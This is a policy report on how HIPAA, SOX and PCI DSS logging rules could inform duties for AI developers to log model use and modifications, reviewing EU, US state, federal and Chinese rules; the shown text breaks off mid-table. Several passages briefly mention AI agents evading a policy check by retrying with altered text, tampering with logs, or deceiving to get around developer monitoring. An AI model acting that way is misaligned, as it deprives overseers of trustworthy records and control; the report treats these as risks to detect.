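# Audit-log rules in HIPAA, SOX and PCI DSS as models for requiring AI developers to keep activity logs

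## HIPAA, SOX, PCI DSS and the idea of an AI activity log

An activity log is a time-ordered record that a computer system automatically keeps of who or what did something in it. In the United States, hospitals, listed companies and shops that take payment cards keep such logs partly because of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Security Rule, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) and the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Since at least 2020, researchers have proposed that developers of artificial intelligence keep comparable records of how their models are used and what changes they make to them. The older rules are a natural place to look for wording, though they differ considerably and were not written with AI in mind.

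### Logs, audit trails and audits

When a nurse opens a patient's chart on a hospital computer, the records software adds a line to a file called an activity log. The line records the user number, the time, the workstation, the patient's record number and the action (viewing). The log holds metadata, meaning facts about the event, and none of the chart's contents.

One log line is not enough to show whether the nurse had a reason to open the chart. An investigator also needs the log-in record that ties the user number to a person, the roster for that night, and any later entries for printing or editing the chart. An audit trail is a set of log records complete and trustworthy enough to reconstruct what happened. In an audit, someone checks such evidence against a rule, such as one that staff may open only the charts of patients in their care, and reports a finding. In log review, which is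 more routine, people or software search the logs for events that need action, whether or not anyone has complained.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the HIPAA rule, uses these words a little more loosely. Its *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) describes an audit trail as a collection of logs from applications, users and systems. AI researchers tend to use the stricter sense. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, a process, from auditability, a property of the system under audit. To be auditable, a system has to leave enough trustworthy evidence behind. In the paper, checking a rule against a record can give the result "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". It also proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, the result is undecidable however many entries there are.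 For example, a hospital with ten million log lines but no record of which nurses had which patients cannot tell whether the nurse at 2.14 broke the rule.

### Three unequal precedents

HIPAA requires logging in one open-ended sentence, while PCI DSS sets out detailed requirements. SOX has no provision on system logs, but companies keep them because auditors want proof that internal controls work.

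Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, partly to standardise electronic transactions in health care, and directed HHS to adopt security standards for the data. According to HHS, it proposed a Security Rule in August 1998, received about 2,350 comments and published the final version in February 2003. The rule is a federal regulation that binds health plans, the clearinghouses that process health transactions, and any provider that sends certain transactions electronically. A 2009 statute made "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them, directly liable as well. The rule protects identifiable health information in electronic form but does not cover paper charts.

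HIPAA's "audit controls" standard, in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing or using patient data. A separate provision requires procedures for regularly reviewing records such as audit logs and access reports. Neither provision specifies which events to log or how often to review the records, and HHS confirmed in 2017 that each organisation decides this based on its own risk analysis.

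HHS deliberately left the sentence open. *HIPAA Security Regulations*, a compilation by the law firm Bricker Graydon, reproduces the department's replies to comments on its draft. One commenter wanted audit controls required only where appropriate and necessary, and without harm to system performance. HHS agreed that a risk analysis should determine how intensive the logging is, but kept audit controls mandatory because they let an organisation assess what happens to the patient data it holds. Another commenter asked for more detail and for the title "Accountability". HHS refused the title because the rule required only the capability to record and examine activity.

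The department generally defends flexibility on the grounds that the same rule binds the smallest provider and the largest multi-state health plan. That argument is much weaker for a rule aimed at frontier developers (the companies that train models above the computing threshold in recent AI laws), because they are few and technically well equipped. HHS has since proposed an overhaul of the Security Rule, but the old sentence remains in force for now. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the department now projects a final version in July 2027 instead of May 2026 and has moved the rule to its list of long-term actions.

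Congress passed SOX in response to two frauds. Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-balance-sheet entities. WorldCom, a telecoms company, admitted in June 2002 that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, and the Act became law a month later. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) is to protect investors by making corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable. It binds companies that sell securities to the US public, and their auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the Act, which also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors.

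SOX leads to logging only indirectly. Section 302 makes the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the company's periodic reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting are effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor must attest to that assessment. An internal control is a procedure that keeps error and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule against the same person entering and approving an invoice. Software now does most of the bookkeeping, so such a rule is useless if a programmer can remove it unnoticed.

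Auditors therefore also test IT general controls. TIBCO's *Process Elements*, a software vendor's manual, lists these as controls over program development, program changes, computer operations, and access to programs and data. Testing the controls over program changes usually depends on the system's own record of changes, from which the auditor takes a sample and asks who requested, tested and approved each one.

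Under SOX, the log is evidence that a control worked, and the company and its auditor decide its form. The governing audit standard is the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers auditing management's assessment of internal control. A PCAOB notice in the Federal Register (2024) set out amendments that put more emphasis on controls over information technology, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

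PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law. In the early 2000s, as theft of card numbers grew with online shopping, the large card companies each ran their own security programme, and in December 2004 they merged these into one standard. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa, has maintained it since 2006. It covers merchants, payment processors, banks and anyone else who stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. The card companies require banks to comply by contract, and the banks require the same of merchants. A merchant that refuses risks losing the ability to take cards. The tenth of the standard's twelve requirements covers logging and monitoring, and specifies which events a system must capture and which fields each entry must contain.

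Whether a government or a private body enforces a rule matters when adapting it for AI. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, including health care, and compared options for AI developers. They rate compliance as most likely under government-enforced standards and less likely under an industry-led certification scheme, which developers would join mainly for their reputation. PCI DSS is private, but merchants can't easily refuse it because card companies control access to card payments. No private body has comparable power over AI developers, so the detailed wording of PCI DSS should be easier to adapt to AI than its means of enforcement.

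### What an AI developer does that a log could record

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually over weeks or months on thousands of chips, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training that adapts the model to a purpose, such as following instructions or refusing to help with weapons.

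A developer can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and one edit to it can alter the answers every customer gets. Staff can also loosen or switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, which are separate programs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording both kinds of change, with prompts, tool definitions and safety policies kept in numbered versions so that an investigator can trace each change to a person and a time. This report uses "modification event" to mean a log entry for any act that changes a model or its safeguards.

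A use event is a log entry recording that a customer, an employee or another program ran a model. Customers reach models through an app or a programming interface (API). The simplest use event is one question and one answer, which is not much more complicated than opening a patient's chart. But an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, may run dozens of commands for a single request. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before an answer or an action. A log can include or omit this text.

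Internal use is a developer's use of its own models within the company, including models it has not yet released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters. Some employees can only send the model prompts, others can fine-tune it, and a few can access its weights. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model outside the company's control.

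Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that earlier work limited the term to systems available only to the company that built them. They instead include any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety evaluations, even if the public can also use it. The wider definition looks safer for a logging rule. Under the narrow one, the logging requirement would end on the day of public release, even though employees might keep using the model for the same sensitive work.

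A single act can also involve both use and modification. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Hospitals and accounts departments have had little reason to plan for software that alters its own successor. An employee's request that an agent fix a training run is a use event, and the agent's resulting edit to the training code is a modification event. The two log entries need a common identifier so that a reviewer can later find out who initiated the change.

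An investigator usually needs records of both how an AI system was used and how it was modified. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable for the customer. The transcript shows what the chatbot advised, but not which fine-tuned version was live that day, which prompt template was in force, whether somebody had pushed through an emergency fix, or who approved it. In many companies, they write, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. HIPAA's audit controls, which focus on activity around sensitive data, are the closer model for logging use, while the SOX practice of testing program changes is the closer model for logging modifications.

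### Where the proposal came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors led by Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, gave an early and full account of audit trails for AI. It argued that outsiders could not check developers' claims about their systems because nobody kept traceable logs of the steps in design, development and operation. It pointed to the flight data recorders on commercial aircraft and to IEC 61508, a functional safety standard used in nuclear power and other industries. AI had no equivalent standard, although developers could already produce records of code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs. The report recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and that they publish the results free of charge.

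*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed and updated the argument for the journal *Science*. It tied audit trails to outside audits. A third-party auditor would see material that a company cannot publish, such as private user data, and would then either vouch for the company's claims or release the findings in anonymous or aggregate form. This works only if the developer has already documented its process and its systems' activity. The paper noted that the standards and logging mechanisms for this did not yet exist across the range of AI applications.

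In 2025, questions about what happens inside AI companies renewed interest in activity logs. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and Pistillo argued that the most advanced systems will run first within the firms that build them, and that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. Kwon and Casper added in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system, and that internal use gives outsiders none of the signals that a public product does. An activity log would at least create a record that a regulator or auditor could ask to see.

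Some newer proposals are nearly as detailed as SOX. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) has a table of evidence an auditor might want, including version histories for training code and configuration files, and logs of API access and query content. It also calls for saved snapshots of the weights so that the auditor can run the kind of change-control test familiar to IT auditors, verifying that the model a company put into service is the one it tested for safety.

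Much of the 2026 work on internal use proposes something weaker than a duty to log. Delaney and colleagues would have a developer report how it monitors access to internal models and whether it logs all interactions with them. Charnock and colleagues include interaction logging among the safeguards a developer might disclose. A developer could answer either request by admitting that it logs very little, whereas a rule modeled on HIPAA or PCI DSS would require it to keep the log.

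The spread of agents added a separate reason for activity logs. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the person who received it complains that it contained information the company should have withheld. Nian and colleagues argue that in most agent systems now in use, nobody could establish with confidence what happened, whether it broke policy and who was responsible.

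### What the log would be for

According to HHS, audit trails help hospitals investigate inappropriate access, track unauthorised disclosures, detect intrusions and application faults, and provide forensic evidence after a breach. An AI log would serve similar purposes, but those purposes favour different designs.

A person or program has to review the log soon after the event to detect misuse, such as a customer planning a cyberattack or an employee getting weapons advice from an unfiltered model. Metadata may not be enough, because a harmful request and a harmless one can look alike until a reviewer reads the text.

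When the aim is to reconstruct an incident, speed matters less and completeness matters more. Nian and colleagues extend their email case to a log that contains the database query and the sent message, but omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent tried again with altered text, and that a human approved the second attempt. An auditor with only those two entries cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or evaded it.

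Logs can deter insiders only if staff know that their access is recorded under their own name and that they cannot edit the record. Such logs may have some effect, since a 2005 work by Vinten and colleagues, cited by Charnock and colleagues, found that employees tend to improve their performance when they expect an audit. But that finding is about audits in general and is little evidence of how spies would behave. Delaney and colleagues note that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

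Delaney and colleagues also treat harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own initiative as an insider threat, on a par with rogue employees. The prospect of an audit is unlikely to deter an AI agent as it might a clerk. The log therefore has to make harmful actions detectable, and the agent must be unable to alter it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, lists audit-trail integrity among current gaps and wants logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

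A log can also give auditors evidence. Logs used for this purpose need to be the most trustworthy, since an outsider is relying on records made by the company under examination, but they may need less detail. To check that someone approved every change to a safety filter, an auditor needs short entries with names, times and version numbers, not customers' conversations. Detecting misuse and reconstructing incidents are reasons to keep whole exchanges and perhaps reasoning traces. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a log this complete may hold personal data and access credentials as well as the task itself, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. HIPAA's audit-controls sentence does not rank these purposes, and an AI rule that copied it would leave each developer to decide which purposes its log should serve.

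## What AI laws already require developers to record

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires automatic logging for some AI systems and sets a minimum period for keeping the logs. This is the closest equivalent in AI law to HIPAA's audit-controls provision. However, the logging articles do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and because they cover systems based on their purpose, they exclude most of a frontier developer's work. American laws on frontier developers cover the right companies but mostly require documents such as safety plans and incident reports, rather than activity logs.

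### The logging articles of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company can largely choose which events to record, but the log must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, and must let both the seller and the customer monitor the system.

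The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Turning a tool that schedules job interviews into one that rejects applicants would probably qualify. Routine edits to a system prompt generally would not, and Article 12 does not require a log entry for each one.

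For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the article does set minimum contents for the log. The log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. PCI DSS specifies log entries in a similar way, but this requirement applies only to one narrow use.

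Article 12 covers how companies build a system. Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name) to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (the organisations that use it in their work). Each must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If a hospital runs a provider's diagnostic software on its own servers, the hospital may hold all the logs, leaving the provider with none to keep.

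Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market, much longer than they must keep logs. If a fault is discovered eight months after it happened, an investigator may therefore find all of these documents but no record of what the system did.

### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

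Some products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, need an outside body's assessment before sale. AI counts as high-risk when it is one of these products or a safety component of one. It also counts as high-risk when its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, courts and elections.

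A provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that reasoning. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

These tests sort systems by purpose, not capability. A simple program that ranks job applicants needs logs, while a frontier model that can find flaws in banking software does not, unless someone builds it into a listed use. That approach makes sense for a law concerned with safety and fundamental rights in particular settings, but it is a poor fit for AI developers' logs, whose purposes include catching employees who misuse an unfiltered model and tracing who changed a safety filter.

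The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the logging articles. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply to Annex III systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, a delay of twelve months. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26(6).

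It did narrow the reach of the Act's logging articles in other ways. It moved AI in machinery to a list of products to which those articles do not directly apply. For the remaining Annex I products, the European Commission may limit the articles where sector rules already give equal or better protection. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider relying on this exemption may need good records of its design changes to show that it still qualifies.

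The same regulation gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over several kinds of system, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Most well-known chatbots fit that description. The office may inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain "all data and documents" that it considers necessary for assessing compliance. Like a court's hold on evidence, such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but it cannot supply records of past events that nobody logged.

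### What the EU code of practice adds

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission published a code of practice for their developers in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories to the code fill in a standard form describing each model's design, size, training data, computing use and energy consumption, and keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers of the most capable models also document how they evaluated the model, what safeguards they applied and how the model fits into larger systems. They keep information about serious incidents for at least five years.

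The forms describe a model at a given stage, and the developer updates them when the model changes. They contain almost no logs of events, so they could show that a company tested a model's hacking ability in March, but not which employees ran the model in April or who switched off a filter in May.

The code's security measures come closer. They include monitoring access to devices that store model weights, with alerts if someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. In practice, such monitoring produces a log. The code also mentions privacy-preserving logging as one possible way to watch for problems after release, but an optional method is much weaker than a standing duty. Unlike PCI DSS, the code does not list which events or fields to record.

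### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for the other two. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

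SB 53 has one clear retention duty. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but must keep the redacted text for five years so that the authorities can later check what it withheld. The clause does not require developers to log who used their models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests of a model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. Amendments in 2026 removed this requirement when they replaced the text with wording close to California's. The requirement would not have covered everyday use, but it would have preserved evidence from the testing itself as well as the company's later account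 of it.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, follows the same outline and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor's report also describes the company's conduct, but the auditor can examine only the activity logs the company chose to keep.

California's approach can require logging indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a promise in the framework to log every access to model weights becomes legally binding. But each company decides what to promise and can later amend the framework, so logging requirements may be strict at one developer and almost nonexistent at another.

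### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a federal version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers only frontier models. Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

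The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The word "log" does not occur in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). "Retain" mostly refers to hiring an auditor or assessor. "Records" are among the things that these outsiders may ask to see, which gives them access to whatever the company has but does not oblige it to create anything. The bill does require companies to keep three kinds of material:

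- A large developer keeps the full report of its annual compliance audit for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.
- Any frontier developer that redacts a publication keeps the redacted information for at least five years.
- A very large developer keeps the reports of its licensed outside assessor, and the materials supporting them, for at least five years.

The phrase about supporting materials is the closest the bill comes to requiring that activity logs be kept. If an assessor examined one month of a year's access logs to test the security of model weights, the developer and the assessor would probably have to keep that month's logs, but the developer could delete the rest.

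Even this duty may be hard to enforce. The clause on fines for very large developers omits the record-keeping subsection from its list of those whose violation is punishable. It does include the neighbouring subsection, which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and places no duty on developers. This looks like a drafting error, but unless Congress corrects it, a developer that threw the materials away would face no fine under that clause.

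The incident-reporting rules depend on developers having logs. A "critical safety incident" includes both unauthorised access to model weights and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company usually learns of unauthorised access from an access log. A developer with poor logs would learn fewer such facts, so the 72 hours might never begin. This gives careless developers some protection, which a separate logging duty would remove.

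Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also add that duty without another statute. The Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and these must address internal governance and the protection of unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A requirement to log access to weights would fit fairly easily under weight protection. Logging ordinary conversations with a released model would be harder to justify on that basis.

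The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is aimed at. A requirement only to keep logs could arguably survive, since it involves no disclosure, audit or report, but a requirement to give those logs to a state regulator would be harder to defend.

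The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. In late August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

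### China's logging guidance

In its AI safety governance framework, China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) asks operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. This is much closer to HIPAA and PCI DSS than the American frontier laws are, because it covers the daily operation of a service as well as the company's plans for it.

The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the EU. The framework and the law fit a company that serves the public over a network more clearly than they fit a developer's private experiments with an unreleased model.

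### The gap over internal use

The EU AI Act's logging articles would not apply if an engineer in California asked an unreleased model, working as an agent, to rewrite part of the training code for its successor. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and writing training code is not a purpose listed in Annex III.

SB 53 applies to the company. A large developer must address catastrophic risk from internal use in its framework and send the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar summary for the federal government and would require the largest developers' outside assessors to examine internal use. But the company would have no legal duty to record who started the agent, which version of the model it ran or which files it changed.

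The EU's development exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions or a provider's own use of a system in the Union for its intended purpose, which counts as "putting into service." A developer that used its own model to screen applicants for its Paris office would therefore need to keep logs from December 2027, because recruitment is on Annex III's list of high-risk purposes. Engineers in the same office could use the model to write training code without this duty, even if the developer released the model publicly, because that task is not on the list.

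A separate exclusion covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built only to assist AI researchers might qualify, though the case is weaker if the company also uses it to support customers or manage its servers.

In their 2026 study of US and EU rules, Kwon and Casper attribute the problem partly to unclear scope and partly to timing. Compliance checks tend to examine a system at one moment, while a company can keep changing an internal model from week to week. A quarterly summary has the same weakness, because by the time an official reads it, the developer may have retrained the model, given it new tools and passed it to another team. A log of modification events would at least show what happened between summaries.

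The law leaves the logging of internal use optional, so the disclosures proposed by Delaney and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues could help regulators find out how common such logging is before they require it.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would make the missing records more important. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could limit the order to particular people or purposes. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover models the developer made by fine-tuning or merging the original, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Officials enforcing such an order would need to know who had used the model and which other models were derived from it, but the bill doesn't require developers to record either.

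The table shows the state of the law in December 2026. In the American rows, "reports" means documents that a company writes about its models, not entries that its systems make automatically.

| Law or guidance | Who must comply | Records, and how long to keep them | Internal use | Model changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, at least six months | Only where the company's own use is high-risk | Logs must help identify substantial modifications | Law, but logging applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
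| EU code of practice | General-purpose model developers that sign | Model documentation, ten years; incident information, five years | Monitoring of access to stored weights; no general log of use | Updated documentation | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Frameworks and reports; redacted text, five years | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Report when releasing a substantially modified model | In force since January 2026 |
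| New York RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Frameworks and incident reports, on California's model | Risk management, no activity log | Reports, no change log | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Frameworks, incident reports and, from 2028, audit reports | No activity log | No change log | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
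| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Audit reports, deployment plus five years; redacted text and assessment materials, five years | Quarterly risk summaries; outside assessment of the largest developers | Report when deploying a substantially modified model | Bill, not enacted |
| TC260 framework | Operators of large-model services | Logs of system and user activity; six months for network logs under the Cybersecurity Law | Aimed at services, not internal experiments | Possibly, as system activity | Guidance |

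## Deciding which uses and changes to log

PCI DSS lists the events that a company must log, while HIPAA leaves the choice to each organisation's risk analysis. Companies subject to SOX track each change to their accounting programs from request to release. A rule for AI developers would probably need parts of all three: a fixed minimum list of events, a risk analysis to extend it, and SOX-style approval for changes to models that other people will use.

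### The PCI DSS list

Microsoft's *Requirement 10*, a guide to meeting the standard with the company's log-in software, reproduces the logging rules of PCI DSS. Logs must be active for all system components and cardholder data, and must capture these events:

- **10.2.1.1:** any individual user's access to cardholder data
- **10.2.1.2:** every action by a person with administrative access, including work done through an application or system account
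- **10.2.1.3:** all access to the logs themselves
- **10.2.1.4:** failed or invalid attempts to gain access
- **10.2.1.5:** changes to log-in credentials, such as new accounts, raised privileges and any alteration to administrators' accounts
- **10.2.1.6:** the creation of new logs, and the starting, stopping or pausing of existing ones
- **10.2.1.7:** the creation and deletion of system-level objects, such as program files and database tables

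Under PCI DSS Requirement 10.2.2, each log entry must record the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the action succeeded, where it originated, and which data, component, resource or service it affected.

An assessor can test a list like this directly, for instance by typing a wrong password and checking that the log records the attempt with all six fields. A company can't leave out failed log-ins by arguing that they pose little risk.

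But a list covers only what its writers thought of. Item 10.2.1.7 of PCI DSS covers creating and deleting system-level objects but does not mention editing them. That matters little in a shop, because administrators' edits fall under 10.2.1.2 and other parts of the standard deal with software changes. But at an AI company, a product manager without administrative access might be able to edit the system prompt, and a rule that copied the list word for word might not require a log entry for the change.

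The six fields also leave out the reason for an action and the name of anyone who approved it. If a thief uses a fraud investigator's password to look up a card number, the entry may look just like the investigator's own.

### HIPAA's open wording and the 2025 proposal

HIPAA's audit-controls provision, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, does not list the events or fields to log. HHS has given examples, which are not requirements, of what organisations normally log: the records that users create, read, edit and delete, the commands they enter, and their log-on attempts, with the time and device for each.

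Open wording adapts easily to new technology. In its January 2025 proposal to overhaul the Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, HHS took the view that the rule already protects patient data that a hospital uses to train AI. But a similar rule for AI developers would let a company that underestimated its model's dangers log very little. A regulator would then have to show that the company's risk analysis was wrong before objecting to the log.

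HHS itself now wants more detail. It wrote in the proposal that, judging by its enforcement experience, a more specific standard would improve organisations' understanding and compliance. The new standard, called "audit trail and system log controls", would make several changes:

- It would cover systems that hold no patient data but could affect its security, such as a server that manages log-ins.
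- Organisations would have to record all activity in those systems in real time. Activity includes creating, accessing, receiving, transmitting, modifying, copying or deleting patient data, the systems themselves or any information in them.
- Organisations would have to test their logging at least once a year.

The proposal also calls for real-time monitoring and alerts. It still doesn't list the fields a log must contain, but organisations would have to collect enough information to understand what each activity was. Its separate access-control standard would require a unique identifier for every user and every "technology asset", a term that includes software. Staff would use separate identities for administrative work.

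For an AI developer, the verbs are more useful than the word "all". "Copying" would plainly include duplicating a model's weights, which the PCI DSS list covers only indirectly. Recording all activity, however, could mean logging every file read in a training run, and most of those entries would never help an investigator.

HHS may also change the proposal, perhaps by narrowing it, before it takes effect. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the proposal drew more than 4,000 comments, many of them about cost and the burden on small and rural providers. The July 2027 date for final action is an estimate.

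Vague terms have drawn complaints too. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-records software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal refers to "authoritative sources" on passwords without naming any, so organisations have to guess how to comply. The complaint is not about logging, but an AI rule that required logs of "high-privilege tools" without defining the term would invite the same objection.

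### Following a change from request to release

The procedure companies follow for changing software under SOX comes from auditors' tests of IT general controls, not from the law itself. Suppose a retailer wants its software to record refunds differently. A finance manager requests the change and explains why, and someone with authority approves it. A programmer writes the new code, and a tester tries it on a copy of the system. Then another person, or release software that the programmer cannot override, moves it into the live system.

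Because of this separation of duties, a programmer who wants to hide stolen refunds needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Auditors draw their sample from the live system's list of changes because a sample of change requests would miss any change that nobody requested.

SOX practice therefore records why a change was made and who authorized it, which the PCI DSS fields leave out. But it covers only changes, so it would not reveal an employee who read confidential accounts without altering them. It also relies on approvers paying attention, and companies need an exception for urgent repairs.

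Ojewale and colleagues would record these steps in the AI log itself. In their design, each approval is a log entry that lists the person responsible, the reason, the model version it covers and any conditions. A separate "risk waiver" entry records a permitted exception and its limits, which would suit urgent repairs. A rule for high-risk systems could require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment, and software could check the order.

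AI researchers run many small experiments that never become products. If each one needed a second person's approval, approvers would probably start approving them without checking. A better rule would log every training run automatically but require approval only when a checkpoint goes to other staff or to customers, or when a change enters the training of a model meant for them.

Agents make it harder to separate duties. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. People still check that code, but Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, also describe a review agent that handles negligible changes with no person involved. If the writing agent and the review agent run the same model, they may overlook the same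 mistakes. For changes to safety filters or reward signals, a rule should require approval from someone other than the person who started the writing agent.

### A schedule of events for AI developers

The table adapts these precedents into a minimum logging schedule. Every log entry would contain the six PCI DSS fields, a session identifier, the model version, and the chain of people and programs behind the action. The last column lists details specific to each event.

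| Event | When the system writes an entry | Additional details |
|---|---|---|
| **Use events** | | |
| Use of an unreleased model | A person or program starts a session, or tries to and fails | Checkpoint, project, stated purpose |
| Use of a version with safeguards removed | Same | Which safeguards are off, who approved access, when the approval expires |
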